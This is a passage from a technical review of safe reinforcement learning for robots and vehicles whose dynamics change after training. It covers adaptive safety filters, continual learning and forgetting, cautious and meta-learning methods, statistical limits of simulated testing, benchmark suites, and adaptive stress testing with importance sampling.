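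They tested the filter on 100 tasks in each of five environments. It immediately improved results in two of them. In a grid-like dark room, the average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and the average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. A four-legged robot's return rose by 31% and its cost fell by 74%. The two-legged HalfCheetah became much more cautious. Its cost fell by 81%, but its return also fell by 39%. The predictions of its next state had the largest errors, which may explain the excess caution.

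For the Point and Car robots, the filtered policy at first had higher safety costs than SCARED alone. From episode 3 onward for Point and episode 2 onward for Car, its costs were 25% and 20% lower, respectively. In a separate comparison, averaged over the whole adaptation period and a range of budgets, they were only 2.1% and 1.0% lower. The robot in these tasks can't sense where the obstacles are and can locate them only by running into them, so a filter that relies on experience can help little at first. This early weakness matters on real equipment, where a collision in the first episode does as much damage as one in the tenth. The filter also exceeded budgets close to zero, the kind a designer would set for a dangerous machine.

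### What each experiment changed and what it held out

All four papers report that a controller stays safer when conditions change, but they changed different things.

| Experiment | What changed | When | What the controller received | What training left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Shielding | Gravity, damping, mass, inertia, friction; in most tasks also extra hazards | Between episodes | The state and the transitions recorded so far | Parameter values outside the training range |
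| Diabetes testbed | The patient's physiology | Between patients | Glucose readings, insulin and meal history | Nine of the ten patients in each age group |
| LILAC+ | Traffic density, driver behaviour, sensor noise | During the test | The simulator's own context label | New context changes in one test condition, though not clearly in the main comparison |
| Latent Q-Barrier Shielding | Positions of goals and obstacles, or the target speed | Between tasks | Earlier episodes of the same task, with rewards and costs | Layouts near the edges, or some speeds within the training range |

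Only Adaptive Shielding and the diabetes testbed change the physical dynamics and leave the controller to infer how. Latent Q-Barrier Shielding keeps the robot's body and the ground the same, so it is evidence about learning an unfamiliar task. The held-out speeds also lie between training speeds, which is a milder test than friction beyond the training range. Kwon and Feng co-wrote three of the four papers, and the function encoder and the glucose predictor share a design, so agreement among the results is weaker support than it would be from four independent teams.

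No experiment in the table requires the controller to notice a hidden change that happens during an episode. The vehicle that is 14 m from the wall when the road turns wet faces this problem. Testing it would need little new software. The experimenter would change one parameter at a random moment, withhold the label from the controller, and count the violations in the following seconds separately from those in the rest of the episode.

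The first two experiments also change only the parameters of the dynamics, so the test equations have the same form as those behind the training data. A function encoder could not represent a brake delay with any choice of coefficients unless the state included past commands. Its basis functions take only the present state and action as inputs, but with a delay of 0.2 s, the next speed depends on the command given 0.2 s earlier. The conformal margin would still widen, because it depends only on the size of the errors. If it widened enough, however, no action would pass, and the filter would select the least bad candidate using an incorrect model.

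## Simulation experiments with controllers that retrain as they run

A controller that keeps training while it runs might learn to allow for slow brakes that no simulator included. But it also risks catastrophic forgetting and acting on a policy that does not yet suit the changed system.

Suppose the vehicle approaching a wall at 10 m/s has learned a single number, the distance from the wall at which it starts to brake fully. Training on dry roads has set this number to 7 m. The road turns wet, and the vehicle needs 12.7 m to stop. If each crash raises the number by half a metre, the vehicle crashes 12 times before it stops short of the wall. Then the road dries, and training moves the number back to 7 m because the reward is higher for faster driving. When the rain returns, the vehicle starts crashing again. A neural network has thousands of weights and could store both distances, but ordinary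 training does nothing to preserve the one not in use.

### Robots that lose legs and get them back

Coursey and colleagues built two simulated benchmarks and adapted a third to measure safety and forgetting together. In the first, HalfCheetah earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds its speed limit. The simulator removes and restores whole legs in this order: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. Each phase lasts a million time steps, or about 14 hours of running at the simulator's standard 0.05 s per step. The second benchmark does the same with Ant, a four-legged robot, but removes both front legs or both back legs at once.

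In the third benchmark, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, with two million steps for each task, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying flat has a cost of 90. The arm itself never changes, so this benchmark tests whether the controller remembers a safety rule more than whether it adapts to altered physics.

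The experimenters ran each algorithm with five seeds. They added up the cost during each visit to a task and averaged the totals. To measure forgetting, they compared the reward at the end of one visit with the reward at the start of the next. If a policy's reward rose from 500 to 1,500 during one visit and was 900 at the start of the next, the forgetting is 600. Dividing by the improvement of 1,000 gives a normalised forgetting of 0.6. For the arm, they used the share of successful attempts instead of the reward.

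### Protecting the weights that matter

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) is a widely used remedy for forgetting. When a task ends, the algorithm saves the network's weights and estimates how much each one matters to the policy's actions. During later tasks it penalises changes to the important ones:

loss = loss on the current task + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its saved value, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The importance Fᵢ measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities depend on that weight. With λ at 10, moving a weight of importance 4 by 0.1 from its saved value adds 0.2 to the loss. The same move adds only 0.0005 if the importance is 0.01. The network therefore learns the new task mainly by changing weights that mattered little for the old one.

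This formula doesn't include cost, so EWC preserves unsafe habits as strongly as safe ones. Coursey and colleagues tested two variants that account for cost. *Safe EWC* subtracts five times the cost from the reward. HalfCheetah's reward per step is roughly its speed in metres per second, so a step at the speed limit earns about 3.2 points. Any step above the limit has 5 points subtracted, so speeding would earn more than staying at the limit only above about 8.2 m/s.

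The other variant, *Cost-Fisher EWC* (CF-EWC), changes how the importance of each weight is calculated and leaves the reward as it is. It divides each recorded step's contribution to that importance by one plus the step's cost. A step above the speed limit counts half as much as a safe one, and a step with the mug lying flat counts 1/91 as much. This is meant to let later training overwrite the weights that produce unsafe actions.

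### What the algorithms remembered

The comparison includes PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost, and three safe learning algorithms (CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID) that have no special protection against forgetting. Experience replay, which mixes stored data from earlier tasks into each update, ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: forgetting | HalfCheetah: total cost | Mug: success | Mug: forgetting | Mug: total cost |
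|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
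| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

On HalfCheetah, CPO's total cost was 93% lower than PPO's, but when an earlier condition returned, CPO had lost more than half of its previous improvement in that condition. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and forgot little, but its reward was 22% below PPO's. Experience replay forgot slightly less than Safe EWC, but the robot barely learned to run, and moving slowly made it easier to stay within the speed limit.

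These averages have a large spread. Safe EWC's cost of 393 has a standard deviation of 452 across seeds and tasks, so its advantage over CPO's 496 could be due to chance. The difference is clearer on Ant, where Safe EWC's cost was 312, with a standard deviation of 66, and the next best algorithm's was 801.

It is also unclear how much EWC contributed. Adding it to PPO left forgetting on HalfCheetah at 0.242, and forgetting fell to 0.180 only with the cost penalty. Coursey and colleagues did not test that penalty on PPO without EWC, so the penalty alone might account for most of Safe EWC's result.

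They tried moving the penalty from the reward to the training loss, and the cost rose to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak relative to the other terms. But the reward, forgetting and cost all match those of PPO with EWC to the last printed digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. That would happen if the algorithm added the recorded cost to the loss as a plain number, because a number that does not depend on the weights does not affect how training changes them.

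CF-EWC did not make the robots safer. On Ant, its cost was 11,209, compared with 9,181 for PPO. It makes unsafe behaviour easier to overwrite, but the robot still learns the new behaviour from a reward that is higher for moving faster.

On the mug tasks, Safe EWC succeeded only 14% of the time. Its low forgetting means little, because a policy that never learned a task has little to forget. The same applies to CPPO-PID, which succeeded 1% of the time. Its negative forgetting score formally means that it did better when it returned to a task. The penalty may be too large for this benchmark, since a mug lying flat incurs a cost of 450 points per step. No algorithm combined high success with low cost.

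The forgetting score covers only task performance, but the costs over time show that an algorithm can forget safe behavior too. When the arm switched from the tap task to the button task, CPO's costs jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC's costs did not jump, but it rarely completed the tasks. With the running robots, every algorithm violated the limit more often just after a change.

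### What the benchmark assumes

The algorithms were given the end time of each task, and EWC depends on this. It saves the weights at that moment and estimates their importance from the last episode. If a detector registered a lost leg one episode late, that last episode would come from the damaged robot, and EWC would protect the weights that mattered while the robot ran a policy unsuited to the damage. Coursey and colleagues leave the effect of imperfect detection open. They suggest that an ordinary safe algorithm might be enough for gradual changes.

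The constraints are also soft. An episode continues after the arm knocks the mug over, and in theory the arm can end the violation by setting the mug upright. The benchmark therefore measures how quickly an algorithm returns to safe behaviour, but it counts the spill against the policy without forbidding it. A related method, Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, has run on a real robot.

### Caution first, then learning

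Training in simulation can prepare a controller for systems it has not yet run on. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presents CARL, a method originally called risk-averse domain adaptation (RADA). CARL first trains an *ensemble* in simulators, a set of neural networks that each predict the next state. The hidden parameters differ between episodes and the networks do not receive them, so the predictions spread over what different systems might do.

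To choose an action, CARL runs many possible action sequences through the ensemble and samples several outcomes for each. An ordinary planner picks the sequence with the best average outcome. One version of CARL, called CARL (Reward), averages only the worst half of each sequence's outcomes and picks the sequence with the best result. Suppose late braking gives a return of 10 in eight of ten predicted outcomes and crashes in the other two, for a return of 0. Early braking gives 7 in all ten. Late braking has the better overall average, 8 against 7, but its five worst outcomes average 6, so CARL (Reward) brakes early.

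The other version, CARL (State), also learns to predict catastrophes such as falls and collisions:

score = average return − λ × predicted catastrophes

The last term is the sum, over all planned steps, of the share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step. The designer chooses the weight λ.

CARL retrains the ensemble on new data as it acts. As the predictions converge, the worst predicted outcomes move closer to the average and the controller becomes less cautious. CARL keeps the simulator data in the training set, which should limit forgetting, but no experiment returns the controller to an earlier system to test this.

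| Task | What varied | Training | Hardest test | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 | Pole falls or cart leaves the rail |
| Running with HalfCheetah | Disabled joint | Other joints | Front foot | Head touches the floor |
| Driving round a corner | Car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.2 | Car touches the road edge |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 | A ball drops |

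The experiments used four simulated tasks, with ten seeds each. The most informative baseline retrains the same kind of model but plans for the average outcome. With the widest car, only CARL (State) completed the turn, by driving more slowly and swinging wider, while the other methods touched the edge in nearly every episode. On HalfCheetah, CARL (State) reached a reward of about 1,400, compared with about 1,200 without caution, and had the fewest catastrophes. It also dropped the balls less often at every size.

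Caution did not always prevent catastrophes. With poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL only delayed the failure. The delay raised its reward, so the reward curve improves even though the pole keeps falling. CARL (Reward) reached a reward of only about 750 on HalfCheetah and dropped the balls more often than the controller without caution. Avoiding low returns evidently worked less well than predicting the catastrophes themselves. The catastrophe counts are better evidence than the reported rewards, which come from the best episode so far and don't show how bad the worst one was.

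CARL accounts only for the bad outcomes its ensemble predicts, so an ensemble trained on dry and wet roads may leave too small a safety margin on ice. A filter with a fixed worst case has the same limitation.

### Claims of safety throughout adaptation

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a controller on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few trials. Safe versions differ in what they claim about constraint violations during learning. In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and Sel (2024) bound the violations averaged over tasks, so violations on a single task may still be large. In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu (2025) claim that the constraints hold at every step of adaptation. They compute each new policy directly from a formula and report up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing on simulated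 locomotion and navigation tasks.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) note in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes a known test task, and they present an algorithm that doesn't need this assumption. In simulation, the algorithm learns a good policy for each of a representative set of tasks, and one policy that is safe on all of them. On the real system, it starts with the safe policy and combines it with the others as it learns which of them suit the task. They prove that, with high probability, every policy it deploys during this process meets the constraint.

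That constraint applies to expected cost, and the combined policy picks one of its members at random for each whole episode. Suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions per episode, the safe policy crashes in 2% of episodes, and a candidate always crashes. A combination that uses the candidate in 8% of episodes has an expected cost of 0.098, so it counts as safe even though it crashes in every one of those episodes.

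The proof also assumes that the real task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and stays the same during adaptation. One policy must satisfy the constraint on every possible task with some margin ξ. For the vehicle, this could be the cautious policy that treats every road as wet. The number of real samples needed grows, according to Ni and Kamgarpour, in proportion to

1 / (ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵)

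times a factor for the variety of tasks. Here ε is the acceptable loss of return. Leaving that factor aside, halving the margin quadruples the number of samples, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. They tested the algorithm in a small grid world.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) requires safety in every state the system visits instead of limiting expected cost. The vehicle near the wall needs this kind of limit. The framework resembles reachability analysis, but the safety value also depends on the information the controller has about the task.

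### Bounds on the total when the system keeps changing

Meta-learning usually treats the new system as constant once the controller meets it. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, instead let the dynamics, rewards and constraints change from episode to episode. The changes may add up to at most a *variation budget* B, which in their theorem also covers changes in the best policy. They measure safety over all M episodes together. Written in terms of cost, the measure is

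total violation = max(0, Σₘ (Cₘ − d))

where Cₘ is the expected cost of episode m and d is the cost budget. For a broad class of systems, they prove that with high probability

total violation ≤ constant × M^(3/4) × B^(1/3)

up to logarithmic factors. The constant depends on the episode length and the size of the model. For systems with a finite number of states, the exponent of M lies between 2/3 and 5/6, depending on the assumptions and on how much return the designer gives up.

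If B stays fixed, the bound on the average violation per episode shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/4). Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many episodes, and the bound on the total violation keeps growing. If the road changes every tenth episode, B grows in proportion to M. The bound on the total is then proportional to M^(13/12), which grows faster than the number of episodes, so it rules out nothing. The bound is useful only if changes become rarer over time.

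The total violation can be zero despite serious accidents, because episodes under the budget offset those over it. Suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions per episode and the vehicle makes 1,000 drives, 900 on dry roads and 100 on wet ones. If it never crashes on dry roads, it is 0.1 under budget on each of those drives, or 90 in total. Crashing once on every wet drive puts it 0.9 over budget each time, which also adds up to 90, so the total violation is zero even though the vehicle crashed 100 times.

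Ding and Lavaei acknowledge that the constraint may be violated in individual episodes. They give supply chains and energy systems as cases where long-run balance is enough, since a surplus can make up for an earlier shortage. The same reasoning does not apply to driving, because trips without incident do not undo the harm from a collision.

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) proves "zero constraint violation", and one version of its method does not need B as an input. But it measures violation with the same kind of sum, in which good episodes cancel bad ones, and the result holds only after enough episodes. For a system with 10 states, two actions and 10 steps per episode, where some policy beats the required safety level by one unit per episode, the main theorem requires more than 10⁵⁵ episodes. Such proofs use generous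 constants, so the algorithm may do well much sooner, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of practical length.

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) bounds the *positive* violation, which counts only the overruns. In the example of 1,000 drives, the positive violation would be 90 instead of zero. The bound grows in proportion to √T + C, where T is the number of episodes and C measures how much the environment changes. This is a stronger kind of result, but it covers changing rewards and constraints, not changing dynamics. It also limits only the total overrun, and a total of 90 could come from 9,000 episodes that each exceed the budget by 0.01 or from the 100 certain crashes.

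The algorithms behind the first two results would also be hard to use on a real vehicle. Both restart at intervals because old data can mislead after a change, so they discard the earlier learning that EWC tries to preserve. At each restart, Ding and Lavaei's algorithm resets the policy to choose all actions with equal probability. The main algorithm of Wei and colleagues resets its estimates so that every action looks as rewarding and as safe as possible, then corrects them by trying the actions. This optimism makes learning efficient because the algorithm quickly tests whatever looks promising. CARL, by contrast, avoids an unfamiliar action as long as a substantial share of its predictions for that action end badly. For a vehicle on an unknown road, an optimistic estimate would favour braking at the last moment, and the algorithm would correct that estimate only after a collision.

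## How much a set of simulated runs can show

A vehicle that crashes in 2% of simulated runs still has a 13% chance of completing 100 of them without a crash. A clean record therefore only limits how high the failure rate can be. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

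upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the formula and the first two rows. The 95% means that if testers used the procedure many times, the bound would be below the true failure rate in at most one test in 20.

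Three million runs of ten seconds would take a real vehicle almost a year of nonstop driving. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) report in *safe-control-gym* that one copy of their simulator runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so the same runs would take between 17 and 35 days, and many copies can run at once. Simulation is therefore often the only practical way to collect that many runs.

If some runs fail, a similar calculation called the Clopper–Pearson bound still works. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use it to decide whether to accept a policy whose inner workings the tester cannot see. They require 90% confidence that the policy fails in at most 5% of episodes. That takes 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails, 184 if five fail and 306 if ten fail. The measured failure rate in the last case is 3.3%, and the gap between that and 5% allows for chance.

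Comparing two policies can take hundreds or thousands of runs. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The same calculation for failure rates of 1% and 2% gives about 2,300. A simulator can reduce the number by replaying identical conditions for both policies. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) tests each policy on the same 1,000 driving scenarios, so a difference between two policies cannot come from one having drawn easier traffic.

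### What the bound covers

The bound applies to the simulator that produced the runs and to the conditions the tester sampled. One policy that GS and colleagues tested drives the Point robot past hazards to a goal. It failed in 2.9% of 10,000 episodes, with an upper bound of 3.3%, and passed. With random noise on its actions, at an intensity of 10% of their range, it failed in 3.0%. With noise on its observations at half that intensity, it failed in 38.9%, far above the 3.3% bound that was correct for the first test.

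The runs must also be independent. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every episode and draw a new starting state and new noise. This makes the episodes independent if the policy has fixed weights and no memory between episodes. A controller that keeps learning carries its weights from one episode to the next, so one early update can cause or prevent many later crashes.

Running many episodes does not make up for training only a few policies. Kwon and colleagues tested Adaptive Shielding with three seeds and 100 episodes per finished policy, which is typical of the field. When estimating how often the training method produces a safe policy, n is the number of trained policies, in this case 3. If all three were safe, the formula would give an upper bound of 63% on the share of unsafe policies. GS and colleagues trained each policy with a single seed, so the corresponding bound is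 95%, even with 10,000 episodes.

The relevant number depends on the claim. A company that will deploy one particular policy with frozen weights can test that policy and ignore the others. A researcher who claims that a method produces safe policies needs 59 training runs, all successful, to bring the bound down to 5%. None of the experiments described so far used nearly that many training runs.

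The bound is not valid if the developer chose the policy for its clean record in the same runs. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies, each of which crashes in 3% of runs, and tests each one in 100 runs. There is a 62% chance that at least one policy has no crashes, and the developer could pick that policy and quote the bound of 3.0%. Testing the chosen policy in a fresh set of runs gives a valid bound.

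Testing one policy under many conditions has the same effect. GS and colleagues used nine combinations of noise and divided the allowed error among them, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each combination needs 88 clean episodes instead of 45 for all nine bounds to hold together with 90% confidence.

### What common scores hide

Suppose two controllers each run for 100 episodes. The first has a cost of 1 in every episode, and the second has a cost of 100 in one episode and 0 in the rest. Both have an average cost of 1 per episode, even if a cost of 100 means a collision.

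A common remedy is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over only the worst share of episodes. For the worst 5%, it is 1 for the first controller and 20 for the second. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) suggests this measure and recommends reporting each objective separately. *Physical AI* cites a different recommendation, the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores. This gives a stable comparison of returns but is a poor measure of safety, because a controller that crashes in a fifth of its runs can have all its crashes in the worst quarter, which is dropped.

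Estimating even an average cost takes many runs. GS and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the average from the possible range of the cost. For the Point robot, 10,000 episodes gave an average of 29 and an upper bound of 44. The failure rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined. They count an episode as unsafe if its total cost exceeds 100, although the training limit on average cost was 25. When they lowered the failure threshold to 25 in tests with small bounded disturbances, the average upper bound on the Point policy's failure rate rose from 3.3% to 47.5%, so a policy with an average cost near the limit could still exceed it in nearly half its episodes.

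The total number of violations in an episode also doesn't show when they happened. In the 2020 study's cart-pole experiments, violations of the position and acceleration limits clustered at certain moments as the cart swung back and forth. After the dynamics change, the important moments are those when the agent is still adapting. Ten speed-limit violations by a robot in the first second after a change are a different problem from ten spread over an hour.

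A policy can also earn a high return and still be unsafe. In experiments by GS and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with TRPO, which ignores cost, completed its task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. Conversely, a policy that ends every episode immediately never breaks a rule but doesn't complete the task. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if either the task or safety fails, and they report the task and safety rates alongside the combined rate.

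The braking vehicle shows how separate scores can be useful. Suppose it approaches a wall at 10 m/s in 1,000 runs. The road stays dry in 900 of them. In the other 100, it turns wet when the vehicle is between 13 and 33 m from the wall, with every distance in that range equally likely. One controller always brakes fully from 7 m. A cautious one always brakes at 3.9 m/s² from 13 m. An adaptive one uses the first controller's rule until a wheel sensor detects the wet road, half a second after the change. It then brakes from 13 m, or immediately if it is already closer. The table gives the expected results.

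| Score | Late braking | Adaptive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in all 1,000 runs | 100 | 24 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on the crash rate | 11.7% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Crashes when the road turned wet | 100% | 24% | 0% |
| Crashes when it turned wet less than 0.5 s before the last chance to brake | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Highest speed at the wall | 6.7 m/s | 6.1 m/s | – |
| Time for the last 50 m on a dry road | 5.57 s | 5.57 s | 6.25 s |

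In total, the adaptive controller avoids three quarters of the crashes and loses no time on dry roads, but the fourth row shows that it gives no protection during its transient. It would still rank first on a single score that added 20 seconds for each crash, because it saves 0.7 seconds on every dry run.

The third row also depends on where the tester chooses to make the road turn wet, which is separate from the controller. If the road could turn wet anywhere between 13 and 100 m from the wall, the adaptive controller would crash in about 5% of the wet runs instead of 24%, while the fourth row would stay the same. A tester who reports only the third row must therefore also say when the changes happened.

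### How test suites introduce shifts

Researchers usually use public test suites, which fix in advance what can change. The 2020 study introduced one of the first, the Real-World RL suite, which has four simulated robots, ranging from a pole on a cart to a humanoid. The tester can vary lengths, masses, damping and friction. In the easiest setting the pole's length varies between 0.9 and 1.1, and in the hardest between 0.3 and 3.0. The suite can draw a new value for each episode, or increase the value gradually and then reset it, as when a machine wears out and is repaired.

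When the experimenters changed such a parameter only after training, the policy often failed completely. The suite can also delay actions and observations, or make a sensor drop out or stick at its last value. All of these lowered the return.

The suite by Yuan and colleagues is smaller, with a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors. It is unusual in giving the controller the equations of motion, so a tester can deliberately give a safety filter the wrong mass and compare it with a policy that never had a model. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with over 60 tasks and changes at any step or episode, at fixed or random intervals.

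| Suite | Changes in the physics | Changes in readings and commands | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite | Lengths, masses, damping, friction | Noise, delays, stuck or missing readings, repeated actions | Physics between episodes, sensor faults during them |
| safe-control-gym | Masses, lengths, inertia, outside forces such as wind | Noise, steps and impulses | Forces and disturbances during an episode |
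| Robust-Gymnasium | Body shape, mass, gravity, wind, objects in the workspace | Random or hostile changes to readings, rewards and actions | Any step or episode |

A suite offers more options than people use in their experiments. Gu and colleagues tested two safe learning algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, on a two-legged walker with noise in its actions or in the observed cost. CRPO's performance quickly got worse, while PCRPO did better with the noise than without it. But the noise was also present in training, so the experiment did not test a shift that the algorithms hadn't trained on. It also did not test changes to the walker's body or the ground.

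Newer benchmark suites add other kinds of realism. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic tasks with changing conditions and incomplete observations, and reports that standard learning algorithms compete well with rule-based controllers. The benchmarks of Coursey and colleagues remove whole legs from simulated robots, which is a more drastic change than any adjustment to friction.

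### Effects that the suite leaves out

A suite that varies only parameters uses the same equations in every run, so extra runs cannot test for a structural error.

Suppose the vehicle drives at 5 m/s and starts braking fully 2.3 m from the wall. The suite draws friction between 0.6 and 0.9. Even at 0.6 the vehicle needs only 2.1 m to stop, so it never crashes in simulation. After a million runs, the upper bound on the crash rate is three in a million. But if the real brakes respond 0.2 s late, the vehicle needs 2.6 m on a dry road and hits the wall at 2.1 m/s on every approach. The million runs cannot reveal this because the simulator omits the delay. Comparing several simulators would not reveal it either if they all omit it.

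The same suite might catch the fault by accident at another speed. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 8.5 m at a friction of 0.6 and 8.4 m on a dry road with delayed brakes, so a policy that passes the friction test at that speed also copes with the delay. A wide range of parameters can therefore sometimes substitute for missing physics, but a tester should not count on it, because the overlap depends on speed.

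The Real-World RL suite includes delays because its designers had met them in practice. Delays can then be varied like any other parameter, but the simulation still omits mechanisms nobody has thought of. A tester can get some idea of how a controller copes with such surprises by leaving a whole mechanism out of training and adding it in testing. GS and colleagues tested a policy for the Car robot, whose training setup lists no delays, with commands arriving up to five steps late. They found it unreliable under delay, though it tolerated some random variation in its physical parameters. It failed 4.6% of the time even without any disturbance, so it had little safety margin. Such a test gives evidence about only the mechanism left out, and an unforeseen one may cause more failures.

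### Searching for failures

Random runs waste most of their time on situations the controller handles easily. The alternative is to look for trouble. *Adaptive stress testing* does this by turning reinforcement learning on the tester's side. A second learning algorithm, the solver, controls the environment and tries to make the system fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop:

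1. The solver chooses a disturbance for the next time step, for example a drop in friction or an error in a sensor reading.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the controller act.
3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The solver receives a reward and uses it to choose better disturbances in later runs.

The aim is the most likely path to a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes it as

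maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

where the a's are the disturbances, the s's are the resulting states, and E is the set of failures. The probability of a path is a product over its steps, so the solver can collect the logarithm of each step's probability as a reward. Suppose the vehicle crashes if the road turns wet just before it brakes, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or if the speed sensor reads low three times in a row, with a probability of 1 in 100 each time. The first path earns ln(0.001) = −6.9 and the second earns 3 × ln(0.01) = −13.8. The solver should settle on the wet road, which is a thousand times likelier.

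Paths that end without a failure receive a penalty. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) defines this penalty as a constant α plus an optional term βf(s) that separates near misses from runs that were never in danger. For the vehicle, f could be the remaining distance to the wall.

The method began in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used it to find likely near-collisions in a prototype system that keeps aircraft apart. The method requires no knowledge of the tested system's inner workings. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to cars and replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures with less effort.

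A simpler search treats the disturbances as a list of numbers and minimises the smallest clearance in the run. The tester tries some combinations of speed, friction and time of change, keeps those with the least clearance, and tries others close to them. This works well if the clearance shrinks gradually as the conditions approach a failure.

With the adaptive controller from the scoring table, earlier runs don't always show where to search next. The controller stops 26 cm from the wall whenever the road turns wet at least 18 m away, so changes at 90 m and 20 m give the same clearance, and comparing them doesn't show which direction leads to danger. Random trials soon hit the dangerous range if only one variable matters. But if ten variables must each fall within a particular twentieth of their range, only about one random trial in ten trillion will meet all ten conditions.

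### Why a search that finds nothing proves little

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes how a search for failures can miss them. A solver rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. In the paper's simulation, a pedestrian crosses the road in front of an automated car. The go-explore algorithm found failures in scenarios that other learning methods could not solve, and it did so without a hint such as the distance between car and pedestrian. A tester using one of the weaker methods would have reported no failures, even though the car was just as unsafe.

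The formula at the start of this section cannot turn such a result into a failure rate, because it assumes that each run is an independent draw from the conditions the system will meet. A search chooses each run based on the earlier ones and, by design, avoids ordinary conditions. Ten thousand attempts that find no failure might mean that failures are extremely rare, or that they occur only under conditions the search never tried.

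A tester can make a search that finds no failures more informative by planting a known fault, such as a controller that ignores one sensor for half a second, and checking whether the search finds it. The tester can also report how many runs the search used and which disturbances it could choose, but neither step gives a probability of failure.

A failure that the search does find is much firmer evidence, since the tester can replay it. It shows that the controller can fail in that simulator. The failure may still come from an error in the simulator, such as an impossible bounce after a contact, so someone has to look at the run before redesigning the controller.

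### Testing rare conditions more often

*Importance sampling* combines the efficiency of a search with an estimate of the failure rate. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are and then corrects for it:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the conditions in run i, and F is 1 if that run fails and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of those conditions in normal operation, and q is their probability in the test.

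Suppose the road is wet in one run out of 1,000, and the vehicle crashes in half of the wet runs and in no dry ones. Its true crash rate is 0.0005. In 10,000 ordinary runs the tester would see about five crashes, but could easily see three or eight by chance. If the tester instead makes the road wet in half of the 10,000 runs, about 2,500 will end in a crash. To correct for the extra wet runs, the tester gives each crash a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 2,500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0005. The typical error falls from 45% of the true rate to 1.7%. The tester would need about 6.7 million ordinary runs to reach the same precision.

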